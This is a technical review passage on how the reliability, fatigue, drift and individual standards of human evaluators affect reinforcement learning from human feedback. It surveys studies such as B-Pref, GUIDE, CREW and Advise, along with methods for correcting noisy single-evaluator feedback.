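Late answers are less of a problem with comparisons because the program knows which clips the evaluator was asked about, but they can still delay training. Kaufmann and colleagues cite an experiment by Christiano and colleagues in which one labeller disrupted training on a task by departing from the usual schedule.

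### The simulated evaluators in B-Pref

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, created a set of simulated evaluators for testing algorithms that learn from comparisons. The tasks are two walking robots and two robot-arm tasks, all simulated and all with a known true reward. For two clips of $H$ steps, a simulated evaluator prefers A with probability

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\left[-\beta\left(\sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{H-t}r_t^A-\sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{H-t}r_t^B\right)\right]}$$

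Here $r_t^A$ is the true reward at step $t$ of clip A. The parameter $\beta$ controls how reliably the evaluator chooses the better clip. At $\beta=0$ the evaluator chooses at random, and in the limit $\beta\to\infty$ the evaluator always chooses the clip with the higher total. The parameter $\gamma$ controls how much the evaluator's judgment depends on the end of the clip, and at $\gamma=1$ every step counts equally.

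Each imperfect evaluator differs from the perfect one in a single respect:

| Evaluator | Behaviour | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Stochastic | Chooses the better clip with the probability above | $\beta = 1$ |
| Myopic | Gives more weight to later steps | $\gamma = 0.9$ |
| Mistaken | Gives the opposite of the correct answer with probability $\epsilon$ | $\epsilon = 0.1$ |
| Skipping | Gives no answer if both clips have a total reward below $\delta_{\text{skip}}$ | $\delta_{\text{skip}} > 0$ |
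| Indifferent | Calls the clips equal if their totals differ by less than $\delta_{\text{equal}}$ | $\delta_{\text{equal}} > 0$ |

The mistaken evaluator most resembles a person whose attention lapses. Half of random answers are right by luck, so reversing 10% of answers has the same effect as giving 20% at random, and a preference of 0.90 again becomes 0.82. The stochastic evaluator is less like a tired person because it errs mainly on close comparisons, whereas someone who isn't looking can also get easy ones wrong. The myopic evaluator resembles a person who starts watching near the end of a clip. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a step ten steps before the last counts 35% as much as the last one.

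The skipping and indifferent evaluators' answers depend on the true rewards, whereas a tired person might skip a question or declare a tie with any pair of clips. The skipping evaluator skips a question only when both clips are poor, and the indifferent evaluator declares a tie only when the clips are nearly equal.

Lee and colleagues tested two leading algorithms with these evaluators. Both learned fairly efficiently from the perfect, skipping and indifferent evaluators, but often did badly with the mistaken and stochastic ones. On the four-legged walking robot, the skipping and indifferent evaluators were even more useful than the perfect one. The arithmetic above, in which random errors kept the order of the rewards, assumes enough labels for the errors to average out. With a limited number of labels, a neural network can fit individual wrong answers, which may explain the poor results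 with the mistaken and stochastic evaluators.

None of these evaluators simulates fatigue or late responses, because each follows the same rule from the first question to the last and answers without delay. The mistaken evaluator is wrong 10% of the time whatever the agent is doing, so it doesn't reproduce lapses that cluster on one kind of behaviour. Each evaluator also has only one fault, although Lee and colleagues note that the faults would be easy to combine. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) still relies on simulated users with added label noise.

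Researchers can simulate fatigue directly. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) describes simulated annotators who work three periods a day for two days. Their mood varies between periods, and their fatigue rises when they pass set numbers of annotations. The simulation can show how a system performs under that pattern of fatigue, but not whether real people follow it.

### What researchers have measured

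*A Design Trajectory Map of Human-AI Collaborative Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2024) describes trainers becoming exhausted as training goes on, and giving feedback that is both less frequent and lower in quality. This is plausible, but there is very little direct evidence for it. Kaufmann and colleagues wrote in 2023 that they knew of no study that had tried to quantify the effect of fatigue in reinforcement learning, or of distraction on the quality of feedback. There still seems to be no published experiment in interactive reinforcement learning that tracks how the quality of one evaluator's feedback changes with time on task.

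Researchers seldom collect the data that such an experiment would need. Coroiu and colleagues reviewed 20 studies in which people gave feedback to robots. Eight measured how much feedback people gave, but only two measured whether it was correct and only one looked at its timing.

Survey research offers some indirect evidence, though answering a questionnaire is quite different from watching an agent that learns from every response. Kaufmann and colleagues cite a study that found people's answers had changed greatly by the later stages of a survey. The evidence on distraction in online surveys is mixed.

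#### Longer runs of the same label

The most detailed recent evidence comes from text labelling. Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, had three students label 3,565 Setswana tweets as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or impossible to judge. After a training round, the students worked through seven batches of about 500 tweets over roughly ten weeks. Their agreement fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last, measured with a version of kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected from random labels.

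The students' runs of identical labels also grew longer, from an average of 1.4 or 1.5 labels in the training round to between 1.7 and 1.9 by the last two batches. The increase was clear for two of the three students, who also produced more runs of five or more from the fifth batch onwards. Agreement fell most sharply between the fourth and fifth batches. Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret the long runs as "autopilot", where someone repeats a label without thinking about each tweet.

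These runs aren't long enough to show autopilot on their own. In the final dataset, about 15% of tweets were positive, 42% negative and 43% neutral. If tweets with those labels came in random order, a careful annotator would produce runs averaging

$$\frac{1}{1-(0.15^2+0.42^2+0.43^2)} \approx 1.6$$

An average of 1.8 could therefore come from a batch with fewer positive tweets, or from someone using "neutral" a little more often. Tiredness could explain the increase, but so could a change in the tweets or in the person's standards.

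The strongest predictor of agreement was how closely in time the students labelled a tweet. Kappa was 0.98 when all three labelled it within a minute of one another, and 0.65 when they were more than a day apart. Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that people who work at the same time have similar energy levels and interpret difficult cases similarly. But students who label the same tweet within a minute of one another may also be sitting together and talking, even if the software hides their labels from one another. If so, conversation would partly explain the high agreement in the early batches, and the later decline would exaggerate any loss of quality.

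The later batches also coincided with university deadlines and exam preparation, which spread the work over more days. Tiredness, workload and the time over which the work was spread increased together, so we can't tell from the study how much each contributed. The study also measured agreement between people, so it doesn't directly show how consistent each person was.

#### Speed is a poor sign of inattention

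Annotators can answer quickly without being careless. The Setswana annotators sped up from about 20 seconds per tweet in training to less than nine seconds by the sixth batch, but most of the speed-up came between the first two batches, when agreement was stable. Tweets they agreed on took about as long as tweets they disagreed on. The annotators had probably become more practised as well as more tired.

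*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) describes a study that timed people as they compared 60 pairs of stories and checked for changes in pace that might indicate fatigue. The researchers kept the data from one very fast annotator, a professional reader whose pace stayed steady. Removing this person's answers changed the overall results by less than 2 percentage points. A steady pace is some evidence against fatigue, but it does not rule out inattention.

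### Why dwindling feedback doesn't show fatigue

Evaluators may give less feedback because they are tired or because the agent is doing well, and policy-dependent feedback fades once the agent reliably does what they want. The amount of feedback is easy to count, but a decline alone doesn't show fatigue. Knox and Stone designed TAMER to ignore silence because of this ambiguity.

An experiment with Tetris partly separates these explanations. In *How humans teach agents*, Knox, Glass and colleagues programmed some agents to choose moves that the agents themselves rated as worse whenever the trainer gave feedback less often. Trainers gave these agents more feedback overall than agents without this behavior. People too tired to continue wouldn't have responded to the worse play, so at least some of the usual decline in feedback must come from trainers seeing less need to intervene. The result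 doesn't rule out fatigue, because a tired person may make an extra effort when something goes wrong. It was unclear whether the additional feedback improved the agents' play.

Technical problems can reduce feedback too. In *Small Data in Long-Term Environmental Vision* (2026), people labelled images in several sessions and could skip any they didn't want to judge. They skipped 402 images (8.4%) in one session and less than 1% in all the others. Of those 402 skips, 354 came in the first half hour, which had begun with repeated server restarts, so the cause was probably the restarts rather than tiredness or boredom.

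To separate fatigue from these other causes, an experiment would have to keep the behaviour constant while the evaluator's time on task increased. It could show the same recorded clips to some people early in the session and to others late, then compare their answers with a known reward. The study by Yu and colleagues came close by replaying 100 robot clips to the same people, but everyone saw the clips in the same order, so tiredness, practice and familiarity increased together. More participants became generous than became harsh, which isn't an obvious effect of fatigue.

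### The rater-state hypothesis

Tiredness might change what people prefer as well as make their judgements less accurate. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that sustained stress could lead people who compare chatbot answers to favour those that acknowledge feelings immediately, offer unconditional validation and wait longer before suggesting anything else. Unlike random lapses, which move preferences towards 50%, this shift would consistently favour one kind of answer, and a language model trained on the labels could learn to validate distressed users too readily.

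Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe two ways this could happen. Workers might carry stress over from another job, such as labelling violent material for a safety filter, which would make their labels depend on their previous assignments. The comparisons themselves might also be distressing, for example when users write about abuse or self-harm, and the labels would then change as upsetting conversations accumulated within a session.

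Public reports on related work describe content moderators and safety labellers who repeatedly see disturbing material, work at high speed and get little psychological support. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say it is still unknown whether people who compare chatbot answers have worked in similar conditions, how often, and whether this affected their labels. They don't claim that it happened in the training of any particular model.

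They also say the hypothesis would be weaker if a rater's preferences stayed stable over a session, or if an apparent change disappeared after controlling for conversation topic, chatbot version and changes in the instructions. Their most direct prediction is that a rater's preference for validating answers grows with total exposure to distressing material. Testing this requires records of individual raters that only the companies have. Even with those records, a correlation wouldn't show that exposure caused the preference unless researchers could separate its effect from that of changes in the work itself. A chatbot's warm tone is weak evidence of stressed raters, since the company may have wanted a warm chatbot.

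## How much the trained agent depends on who gave the feedback

The GUIDE study is the largest direct test of whether an evaluator's quirks change what the trained agent does. Zhang and colleagues had 50 adults train agents by moving a cursor to rate them. Most earlier studies of real-time human guidance had fewer than ten participants, often including the system's designers.

### Fifty untrained evaluators

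The participants had no training and knew nothing about the algorithms or the games. Zhang and colleagues asked them only to assess how well the agents were doing at Bowling and two maze games, Find Treasure and Hide-and-Seek. In Bowling, the agent chooses where to release the ball, when to start steering it and in which direction, and scores a point for each pin knocked down over ten rolls.

Each participant first took six cognitive tests, with six trials in each:

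| Test | Task |
|---|---|
| Eye alignment | Line up a ball with a target on the other side of the screen |
| Reflex | Click as soon as the screen turns from yellow to green |
| Theory of behaviour | Watch a ball move in a fixed pattern, then predict where it will be a second after it starts moving again |
| Mental rotation | Find the one piece out of three that can't be rotated to match a target |
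| Mental fitting | Find the one piece out of three that fits a target |
| Spatial mapping | Watch an agent with a narrow view cross a maze, then pick out the maze from three |

Zhang and colleagues compared the agents trained by the 15 people with the highest test scores to those trained by all 50. The high scorers' agents performed better and came closer to agents trained on feedback that experts had programmed. The programmed feedback rewarded exploring until the target came into view, then rewarded getting nearer to it. Zhang and colleagues treat it as an upper bound because it had no noise or delay.

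The paper plots the two groups' results as curves but doesn't give a number for the gap between them. The comparison also understates the difference between strong and weak evaluators, because the 50 include the top 15. The gap between the top 15 and the other 35 must be about 1.4 times as large (50/35).

Even so, feedback from untrained people was useful on average. In the two maze games, the agents trained by all 50 people beat ordinary reinforcement learning by a large margin. They also beat a version of Deep TAMER, which learns only from human feedback, by up to 40 percentage points in success rate.

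People who ranked higher on the tests tended to train better agents (p = 0.001), and the two puzzle tests, mental rotation and mental fitting, were the best predictors. The strength of the relationship is unclear because the paper reports a Pearson correlation of 7.522, and a correlation can't exceed 1. With 50 people, a correlation of about 0.45 would be enough to give a p-value of 0.001, and it would leave about four fifths of the variation between agents unexplained.

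Zhang and colleagues also plotted the share of people whose agents had reached various score milestones at several points in training. They don't list the shares, but they report that GUIDE and Deep TAMER were close in Bowling and that more people's agents reached the milestones with GUIDE in the maze games. One likely reason is that GUIDE's agents also learn from the game's own reward, so they have another signal when the evaluator's feedback is poor.

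#### The companion study

*CREW* (Zhang, Ji and Chen, 2024) describes a companion study in which 50 people trained Deep TAMER agents on the same games by clicking positive and negative buttons. They had five minutes for Bowling and ten for each other game. The gap between the top 15 and all 50 was clearest in Find Treasure, which was also the only game where overall test scores significantly predicted the agent's performance (p < 0.01).

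Results for individual tests were similar. People who did well at theory of behaviour, mental rotation and mental fitting trained better Find Treasure agents, and people with quick reflexes trained better Hide-and-Seek agents. These four results were the significant ones among 15 pairs of tests and games, and chance alone would produce about one at the usual 5% threshold. The analysis left out people with extreme test scores. It also left out the spatial mapping test, on which the remaining people all did equally well. Zhang and colleagues call this work an early exploration in the CREW paper and decline to draw a general conclusion from it.

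The two studies used the same tests, games, number of people and $20 payment. They may have shared participants, so CREW shouldn't count as an independent replication.

The results also depend partly on luck, because reinforcement learning can give different results between runs even with identical feedback. In CREW, each person trained only one agent per game, so one person's failure to reach a milestone could be bad luck. Taking the mean over 15 or 50 people averages out much of this variation.

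### Why test scores don't identify the fault

Someone who does well on the tests could give better feedback for several different reasons. They may react faster, so that their ratings match the right actions. They may keep better track of where the agent is in the maze and so misjudge fewer of its moves. Or they may be trying harder, since a person who rushes through the tests probably won't watch the agent closely either. All six tests gave people between two and eight seconds to respond, which could also favour people who play a lot of computer games.

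Each of these explanations predicts the same link between test scores and agent performance. In Huang and colleagues' simulation, agents learned more slowly when feedback came later or was less accurate, so we can't tell from a weak agent which problem its evaluator had.

The tests also have little to do with bias in the sense used here. A person could rotate shapes perfectly and still have an odd idea of how to search a maze. So the GUIDE results are good evidence that the choice of evaluator affects the agent, but only weak evidence that the reward model learned an evaluator's personal quirks.

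Small differences between evaluators may also grow during a session. If an agent gets helpful ratings in the first few minutes, it starts finding the treasure and earning the 10 points, so its evaluator sees more good play to approve of. Another evaluator, with slightly worse timing, may spend most of the ten minutes watching an agent wander. The two evaluators' later ratings would then differ partly because they were watching different behaviour.

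Researchers could break this loop by having everyone rate the same recorded episodes. They could then measure each person's delay and accuracy, and check whether test scores still predict the agent's quality among people whose feedback is equally fast and accurate. If so, something else about the high scorers' feedback would have to explain the difference in quality.

### Separate reward models for eight people

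Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, came closer to isolating the effect of the person giving feedback. Their eight participants rated clips of simulated robots from a fixed collection, so nobody's feedback changed what they saw next. Seven people rated Reacher, an arm that must move its tip to a target and hold it there. Six rated Hopper, a one-legged robot that must keep hopping forward. For each person and task, Kharyal and colleagues took 100 ratings, fitted five reward models to them and trained a new agent on each model. Averaging over the five runs removes much of the chance variation between them.

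The participants chose their own rating scales and used 4 to 12 classes. Some put only one clip in a class. Participants also often gave different ratings to clips with similar true scores, which a simulated evaluator working from the true score wouldn't do.

Kharyal and colleagues designed their method, R4, to cope with such differences. It takes one clip from each of a person's $n$ classes, predicts the total reward of each clip, and ranks the clips by that prediction. The loss compares the predicted rank $\hat{R}$ of each clip $\tau_i$ with the class $c$ that the person gave it:

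$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\big(\hat{R}(\tau_i)-c(\tau_i)\big)^2$$

If a person puts three clips in classes 1, 2 and 0, and the model ranks them 0, 2 and 1, the loss is $(1+0+1)/3$, or about 0.67. Only the order of the classes matters, so one person's "6" doesn't have to mean the same as another's, and the steps between classes don't have to be equal. An older method, rating-based reinforcement learning (RbRL), instead sets boundaries between the classes and pushes every clip in a class towards the same predicted total reward.

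The table shows the true scores of the trained agents. Higher is better, and Reacher scores are negative.

| Task | Method | Average final score | Standard deviation between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | R4 | -27.65 | 6.71 |
| Reacher | RbRL | -44.62 | 5.62 |
| Hopper | R4 | 1,410 | 239 |
| Hopper | RbRL | 724 | 364 |

In Hopper, the spread between people was 17% of the average score with R4 and 50% with RbRL. Both methods learned from the same people's ratings, so how much an agent depends on its evaluator is partly a property of the algorithm. Switching methods also changed the average score by 686 points, which is more than the typical difference between people under either method. Reacher doesn't show the same reduction in spread, although R4's average was better there too. (The p-value given for the Reacher scores matches a test on five people rather than seven, so the spread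 may leave two of them out.)

Agents trained on ratings generated from the true score were only slightly better than agents trained on human ratings. This is evidence against a strong dependence on the evaluator, at least under very favourable conditions like these. Kharyal and colleagues told participants what good and bad behaviour looked like. For Reacher, they ranked the behaviours: staying near the target was best, then reaching it several times, then reaching it once and leaving. Participants could practise as long as they liked, replay clips and skip any they were unsure about. Seven of the eight had a background in computing, including three in reinforcement learning. The GUIDE participants had to judge a moving agent in real time with hardly any instructions, which leaves much more room for people to differ.

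R4 doesn't remove a person's bias either. Kharyal and colleagues show that when ratings are noisy, the loss is smallest if each clip's predicted rank equals its average rating. The model therefore recovers the correct order as long as the person's average ratings follow that order. If someone consistently rates a fast, jerky reach above a slow, steady one, the model learns that preference.

### Predicting a person from their own past judgments

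If evaluators have stable personal standards, one person's past judgments should predict their next ones better than other people's judgments do. He, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested this on chatbot answers in *PERSONAJUDGE*, without training a reward model or an agent. Thirty-two trained annotators compared pairs of answers for helpfulness, harmlessness or both, and could choose either answer or "neutral". The researchers then gave language models one to eight examples of a person's judgments and had them predict that person's choices on 60 other pairs.

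The predictions were right 47.7% of the time for harmlessness and 51.5% for helpfulness with the person's own examples, compared with 45.0% and 47.1% with examples from other annotators. Both differences are statistically significant but only about 3 and 4 percentage points. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

He and colleagues call the individual signal "genuine but modest", but some of their evidence for it is weaker than it looks. On pairs where a person disagreed with the majority, the models matched the person's choice about 36% of the time. He and colleagues point out that predicting the majority's choice would always be wrong on these pairs, but a random guess would be right 33% of the time. Overall, always predicting a person's most frequent answer did about as well as the models.

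The advantage may be this small because the annotators judged most pairs by similar standards, or because a few examples reveal too little about a person's standards. The second reason must be at least partly true, because the predictions improved when the examples included the person's spoken explanations of their choices. With eight such examples, the most reliable setup reached 58.1% for harmlessness and 55.8% for helpfulness. Nobody judged the same pairs twice, so some of the remaining errors may come from people who wouldn't have repeated their own answers.

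The habit of choosing "neutral" did carry over between tasks. Among the ten people who judged both helpfulness and harmlessness, those who often chose it on one task also tended to choose it on the other (r = 0.728). If such a person were the only evaluator, a reward model would learn little from their many ties about which answers are better, whatever they were judging.

### Correct advice mattered more than frequent advice

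Real evaluators who differ in accuracy usually differ in other ways too, but simulations can vary one thing at a time. Cruz, Magg and colleagues (2019) did this in *Improving interactive reinforcement learning* with a simulated robot that had to wipe a table, moving a cup out of the way as it went. The robot earned a reward of 1 for finishing and lost 0.01 for each ordinary step. If it made a serious mistake, such as trying to pick up an object while already holding another, it lost 1 and the attempt ended.

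The trainer was a second program that had already learned the task. It recommended actions before the robot took them, instead of rating them afterwards. Cruz and colleagues varied how often it gave advice and how likely the advice was to be right. They call the likelihood of correct advice "consistency", so even a trainer that always repeats the same mistake has low consistency.

When 75% of the advice was right, robots did no better than without a trainer, and more frequent advice made them slightly worse. When all of it was right, they did much better, even if they followed only a quarter of it. Most of the improvement came as accuracy rose from 80%, where advice made almost no difference, to 95%, where it helped almost as much as perfect advice.

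The penalty for serious mistakes helps to explain this. Suppose that the robot follows all its advice and that any wrong advice ends the attempt. This exaggerates the danger but keeps the arithmetic simple:

| Chance that advice is right | No errors in 5 pieces of advice | No errors in 10 pieces of advice |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33% | 11% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% |

A less accurate trainer who intervenes more often has more chances to ruin the attempt. Wrong ratings do less harm because they don't force the agent to do anything and later ratings can outweigh them. The robot car in Arakawa and colleagues' maze learned its task even though the software misread about 15% of facial expressions. So the jump between 80% and 95% probably doesn't apply to GUIDE, although accuracy may still matter more than quantity there.

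Cruz and colleagues also found that the best performer wasn't the best teacher. There were two ways to finish the cleaning task. One program nearly always took the shorter route and earned the most reward, but it had learned almost nothing about situations off that route. Another had practised both routes and earned less. Robots that learned from the second program improved faster and earned more reward in the end, because a beginner often gets into situations that an expert avoids. A team that picks its only evaluator by how well they play the game could likewise end up with a worse teacher.

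### When agreement between evaluators didn't help

In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) found no meaningful benefit from training only on labels that people agree about. They trained a simulated two-legged robot to stand, walk and run from comparisons between pairs of clips. Fifty people judged each pair, and the majority answer became the label. More than 2,000 people took part in total.

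After the first round of feedback, Metcalf and colleagues trained separate agents on the 100 pairs with the most agreement, 100 random pairs and the 100 pairs with the least agreement. A score of 1 means the agent earned as much true reward as one trained directly on the true reward.

| Pairs used for training | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most agreement | 0.55 | 0.56 | 1.08 |
| Random | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
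| Least agreement | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.87 |

The pairs with the most agreement did worse than random pairs for standing and walking. For running they did better, but by less than a standard deviation. The pairs with the least agreement did worst on all three tasks, so agreement mattered somewhat.

This is compatible with the GUIDE results. GUIDE compared people, each of whom supplied all the human feedback for their own agents, while Metcalf and colleagues compared questions, using labels that each combined the votes of 50 people. A careless or eccentric person could change only one of those 50 votes. If each person picked the better clip 60% of the time and their mistakes were independent, the majority would be right about 92% of the time, so better annotators could improve the labels much less.

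In the first round of feedback, individual annotators hardly agreed with one another (their kappa was about 0.1), yet their majority labels trained better agents than labels from a program that always chose the clip with more true reward. The scores were 0.66 against 0.54 for standing, 0.87 against 0.69 for walking, and 1.01 against 0.96 for running. Metcalf and colleagues think the crowd had an advantage because people could label two clips of aimless flailing as equally good, while the program always picked one. They didn't train any agents on one annotator's labels, which would have allowed a direct comparison with GUIDE.

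Selecting pairs by agreement also changes which behaviour the reward model learns about. People agree most when one clip is obviously better, so the selected pairs may contain few close comparisons. A more reliable evaluator can improve the labels on both easy and difficult pairs.

Agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, either. Kappa had risen to 0.45 by the last round of feedback, but from then until the end of training, the agents trained by the crowd fell behind those trained by the program. The crowd's agents averaged 0.61 for standing, 0.80 for walking and 0.53 for running, compared with 0.96, 0.91 and 0.60 for the program's. Metcalf and colleagues suggest that people find it hard to choose between clips once both are close to the target behaviour. They found that the robot the crowd had taught to walk was actually running, because both its feet were leaving the ground at once.

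## Correcting the feedback of a single evaluator

Suppose an evaluator prefers clip A to clip B in 80% of comparisons. They could be a careful judge who sees a small difference or a careless one who sometimes misses a large difference. Both produce the same labels, so a program can't correct for carelessness using the labels alone. The correction requires an assumption about the evaluator or an outside reference.

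### What one person's labels can't reveal

Liu, Shi and Sun describe a common extension of the Bradley-Terry model, which adds a number $\beta$ for the evaluator's reliability:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(r_A-r_B)}}$$

The probability of each choice depends only on the product of $\beta$ and the reward gap. A careful judge with $\beta = 2$ who sees a gap of 0.7 and a careless judge with $\beta = 0.5$ who sees a gap of 2.8 both choose A 80% of the time. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) separates $\beta$ from the reward gap by requiring the weights in the reward function to add up to 1. This requirement is an assumption about the rewards that can't be confirmed from the labels.

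If $\beta$ is the same for every comparison, a wrong value scales all the rewards without changing their order. The size of the rewards still matters when a program adds them to a game's own reward or weighs them against a KL penalty. If $\beta$ varies between comparisons, the order can change too.

Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, analyses this more general case. The log-odds of choosing A over B are

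$$\ell_{AB} = \eta_{AB} + \beta_{AB}\,(R_A - R_B)$$

where $R$ is the reward the person would assign after careful thought, $\beta_{AB}$ is the attention they pay to this pair, and $\eta_{AB}$ is a default tendency, such as favouring a familiar format. An even split between A and B can mean that they are equally good, or that the evaluator didn't notice an important difference. Xing proves that the problem is as bad as it could be. For any set of rewards at all, some pattern of default tendencies would produce exactly the observed choices. More labels of the same kind don't help.

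A stable bias can fit the Bradley-Terry model perfectly. If the evaluator's attention is constant and they add a fixed amount $b$ to their score for each behaviour, the model learns $\beta R + b$ and predicts all their choices correctly.

Uneven attention, by contrast, can be detected in the labels. In an example adapted from Xing, A deserves a reward of 2, B deserves 1 and C deserves 0, but the evaluator looks closely only when comparing B with C. They choose A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% of the time, and B over C 88% of the time. The majority choice is correct for every pair, but when all three pairs are equally common, the fitted rewards are about 1.0 for A, 1.1 for B and 0 for C, so the model ranks B first. This happens because B's frequent wins over C raise its reward more than its narrow losses to A lower it.

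If a single reward function explained these choices, the log-odds of A over C would equal the log-odds of A over B plus those of B over C, which is $0.4 + 2.0 = 2.4$. The observed value is 0.4. A project could look for such mismatches in one evaluator's labels if that person compared the same behaviours many times, but this test would miss a stable bias like $b$. Xing applied the test to 15,001 votes on chatbot answers and found more inconsistency than chance would produce (p = 0.008). However, those votes came from many people and covered different prompts, which can cause the same pattern.

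### Calibrating against a known reward

One outside reference is a practice task where the right answers are known. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, told people what reward to use, asked for feedback based on it, and chose the $\beta$ that best explained their answers. If one clip's reward is known to be 1 higher than another's, someone who picks the better clip 73% of the time has a $\beta$ of 1, and someone who picks it 62% of the time has a $\beta$ of 0.5. Calibration took only 20 answers, five for each of four practice rewards.

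In simulated grid worlds, the fitted $\beta$ led to much better reward estimates than the usual default of $\beta = 1$ when the feedback was poor. Overestimating reliability did more harm than underestimating it. To see why, suppose an evaluator wrongly rejects a clip whose true reward is higher by 2. The true rewards give this answer a probability of 12% if the program assumes $\beta = 1$, but only 0.25% if it assumes $\beta = 3$, so a single mistake then counts heavily against the correct reward function. If the evaluator never makes mistakes, the true rewards remain among the best explanations whatever $\beta$ the program assumes.

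*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cautions that calibration with a known reward isn't feasible for most tasks, and that fatigue may change a person's reliability. The practice task measures how well people apply a reward they are given, so an evaluator who dislikes wall-following could score perfectly on it and then go back to rating wall-following low.

### Comparing ratings within short windows

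Instead of using a calibration task, Ji and Chen's single-evaluator method, Pref-GUIDE Individual, assumes that an evaluator's standards stay constant for five seconds at a time. It takes a window of ten consecutive ratings from GUIDE's recordings, compares all 45 possible pairs, and labels the higher-rated behaviour in each pair as preferred. Ratings less than 0.1 apart count as equal under the tie rule described earlier. The method then moves the window along the recording and trains a Bradley-Terry model on all the labels.

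This removes slow changes in strictness. In the earlier example, averaging ranked following the wall above heading for the treasure. Comparisons within five seconds would rank them correctly, as long as the two behaviours sometimes occur that close together. If they don't, the model has to rank them through comparisons with other behaviours. The method also discards the size of each difference, so a gap of 0.2 and a gap of 1.5 produce the same label.

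The conversion does not correct for a dislike of walls, because the evaluator rates walls lower in every window. It only partly corrects for lapses of attention. In the earlier example, a cursor left at 0.8 produced 20 wrong ratings for pushing against a wall. If the window moves one rating at a time, these ratings form 135 different pairs with one another, all of which become ties. They also form 90 pairs with the ratings just before and after the lapse. If the evaluator was rating the agent below 0.7 at those times, all 90 pairs are labelled as preferences for pushing against the wall.

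#### Results

Ji and Chen started every method from the agents that GUIDE had saved at the end of the human phase, so the methods differed only in how they continued training. Pref-GUIDE Individual beat GUIDE in all three games with the 15 highest-scoring evaluators, but with all 50 it scored slightly lower than GUIDE in Find Treasure.

Weaker evaluators' feedback could hurt this method in particular, and poor timing is one way it could do so. A rating that the program places one second too late is off by two positions in a window of ten, which can easily reverse a comparison between neighbouring moments. GUIDE's regression can still learn from an evaluator who rates good episodes higher than bad ones overall, even if their ratings from moment to moment are unreliable. Short windows lose most of this difference between episodes. Nobody has tested this explanation.

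Performance dropped noticeably when Ji and Chen removed either the short windows or the tie rule. However, they ran these tests only on the top 15 evaluators, so the results don't show whether either part helps with the people whose feedback most needs correcting. They also used the same window length and tie threshold for all 50 people. They suggest a warm-up phase to choose these settings for each person, which would make sense for someone who barely moves the cursor and would otherwise produce mostly ties.

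#### Did the evaluators' standards drift?

The case for short windows depends on people changing their standards during a session. To check this, Ji and Chen passed the recorded clips through DINO, a network that turns images into lists of numbers, and plotted clips with similar numbers close together. If people had rated similar behaviour consistently, neighbouring clips would have had similar ratings, but in the two maze games there was no clear pattern. Ji and Chen then picked eight clips from each game and, for each one, found the most similar clip at least 100 steps away. The pairs they show look almost identical but have very different ratings.

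This is good evidence of inconsistent ratings but weaker evidence of drift, because random noise would also give similar clips different ratings. To tell the two apart, one could check whether similar clips a few seconds apart have closer ratings than similar clips several minutes apart, and whether the later ratings tend to be harsher.

Some of the differences may not be inconsistencies. Each clip contains only three images, so it can't show whether the agent is entering a corridor for the first time or the fifth, and a sensible evaluator would rate the two cases differently. DINO may also miss a small detail that matters a lot in the game, such as which way the agent is facing.

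The drop in performance without short windows supports the method more directly. It still doesn't show that drift is the reason, because moments within five seconds of each other also share the same part of the maze and recent history.

### Treating feedback as evidence about the best action

Another approach is to treat approval as evidence that an action is right and decide how strong that evidence is. *Policy Shaping* (Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, 2013) introduced Advise, an algorithm that does this. Like COACH, Advise uses feedback to change the policy without fitting a reward model.

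The evaluator labels actions "right" or "wrong", and each label is correct with probability $C$, the consistency. Let $d$ be the number of "right" labels minus the number of "wrong" ones for an action in a particular state. If the action is equally likely to be good or bad beforehand, Bayes' rule gives the probability that it is good:

$$P(\text{good}) = \frac{C^d}{C^d + (1-C)^d}$$

With $d = 2$ and $C = 0.8$, this is $0.64/(0.64+0.04)$, or about 0.94. If the evaluator's true consistency is only 0.6, the correct value is $0.36/(0.36+0.16)$, or about 0.69. Each extra approval multiplies the odds by 4 in the first case and by 1.5 in the second.

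Advise multiplies these probabilities by the ones the agent has learned from its own experience. Suppose that, from experience alone, the agent would choose one action 30% of the time and a second action 70% of the time, but the evaluator has approved of the first twice. The agent then chooses the first action 87% of the time if $C = 0.8$ and 49% of the time if $C = 0.6$.

Griffith and colleagues tested Advise on small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger with a simulated teacher, and gave the algorithm the true probability that the teacher's labels were correct. When only 55% of the labels were correct, Advise performed about as well as an agent with no teacher, or better. Methods that turned the labels into rewards sometimes did much worse than that agent, because their settings suited reliable feedback.

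Griffith and colleagues also tried wrong values of $C$ with a teacher who was right 80% of the time. Assuming 0.55 wasted most of the feedback, while assuming 1.0 sped up learning. They therefore recommend a slight overestimate, whereas Ghosal and colleagues advise the opposite. The amount of feedback probably explains the disagreement. The simulated teacher commented on half of all actions over 300 games, so later labels could outweigh the mistakes, whereas Ghosal and colleagues estimated each reward function from five answers. Griffith and colleagues also warn that overestimating $C$ can lead to a worse policy when feedback is rare.

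#### When the same mistake repeats

Advise assumes that the evaluator knows the right answer and that random errors alter the feedback before it reaches the agent. Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015) point out in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* that someone who misjudges an action in a state once may be more likely to misjudge it there again.

If an evaluator wrongly labels wall-following as bad five times in the same place, then $d = -5$, and with $C = 0.8$ the probability that wall-following is good falls to about 0.1%. Even if $C$ is correct on average, the formula treats five repetitions of one opinion as five independent pieces of evidence.

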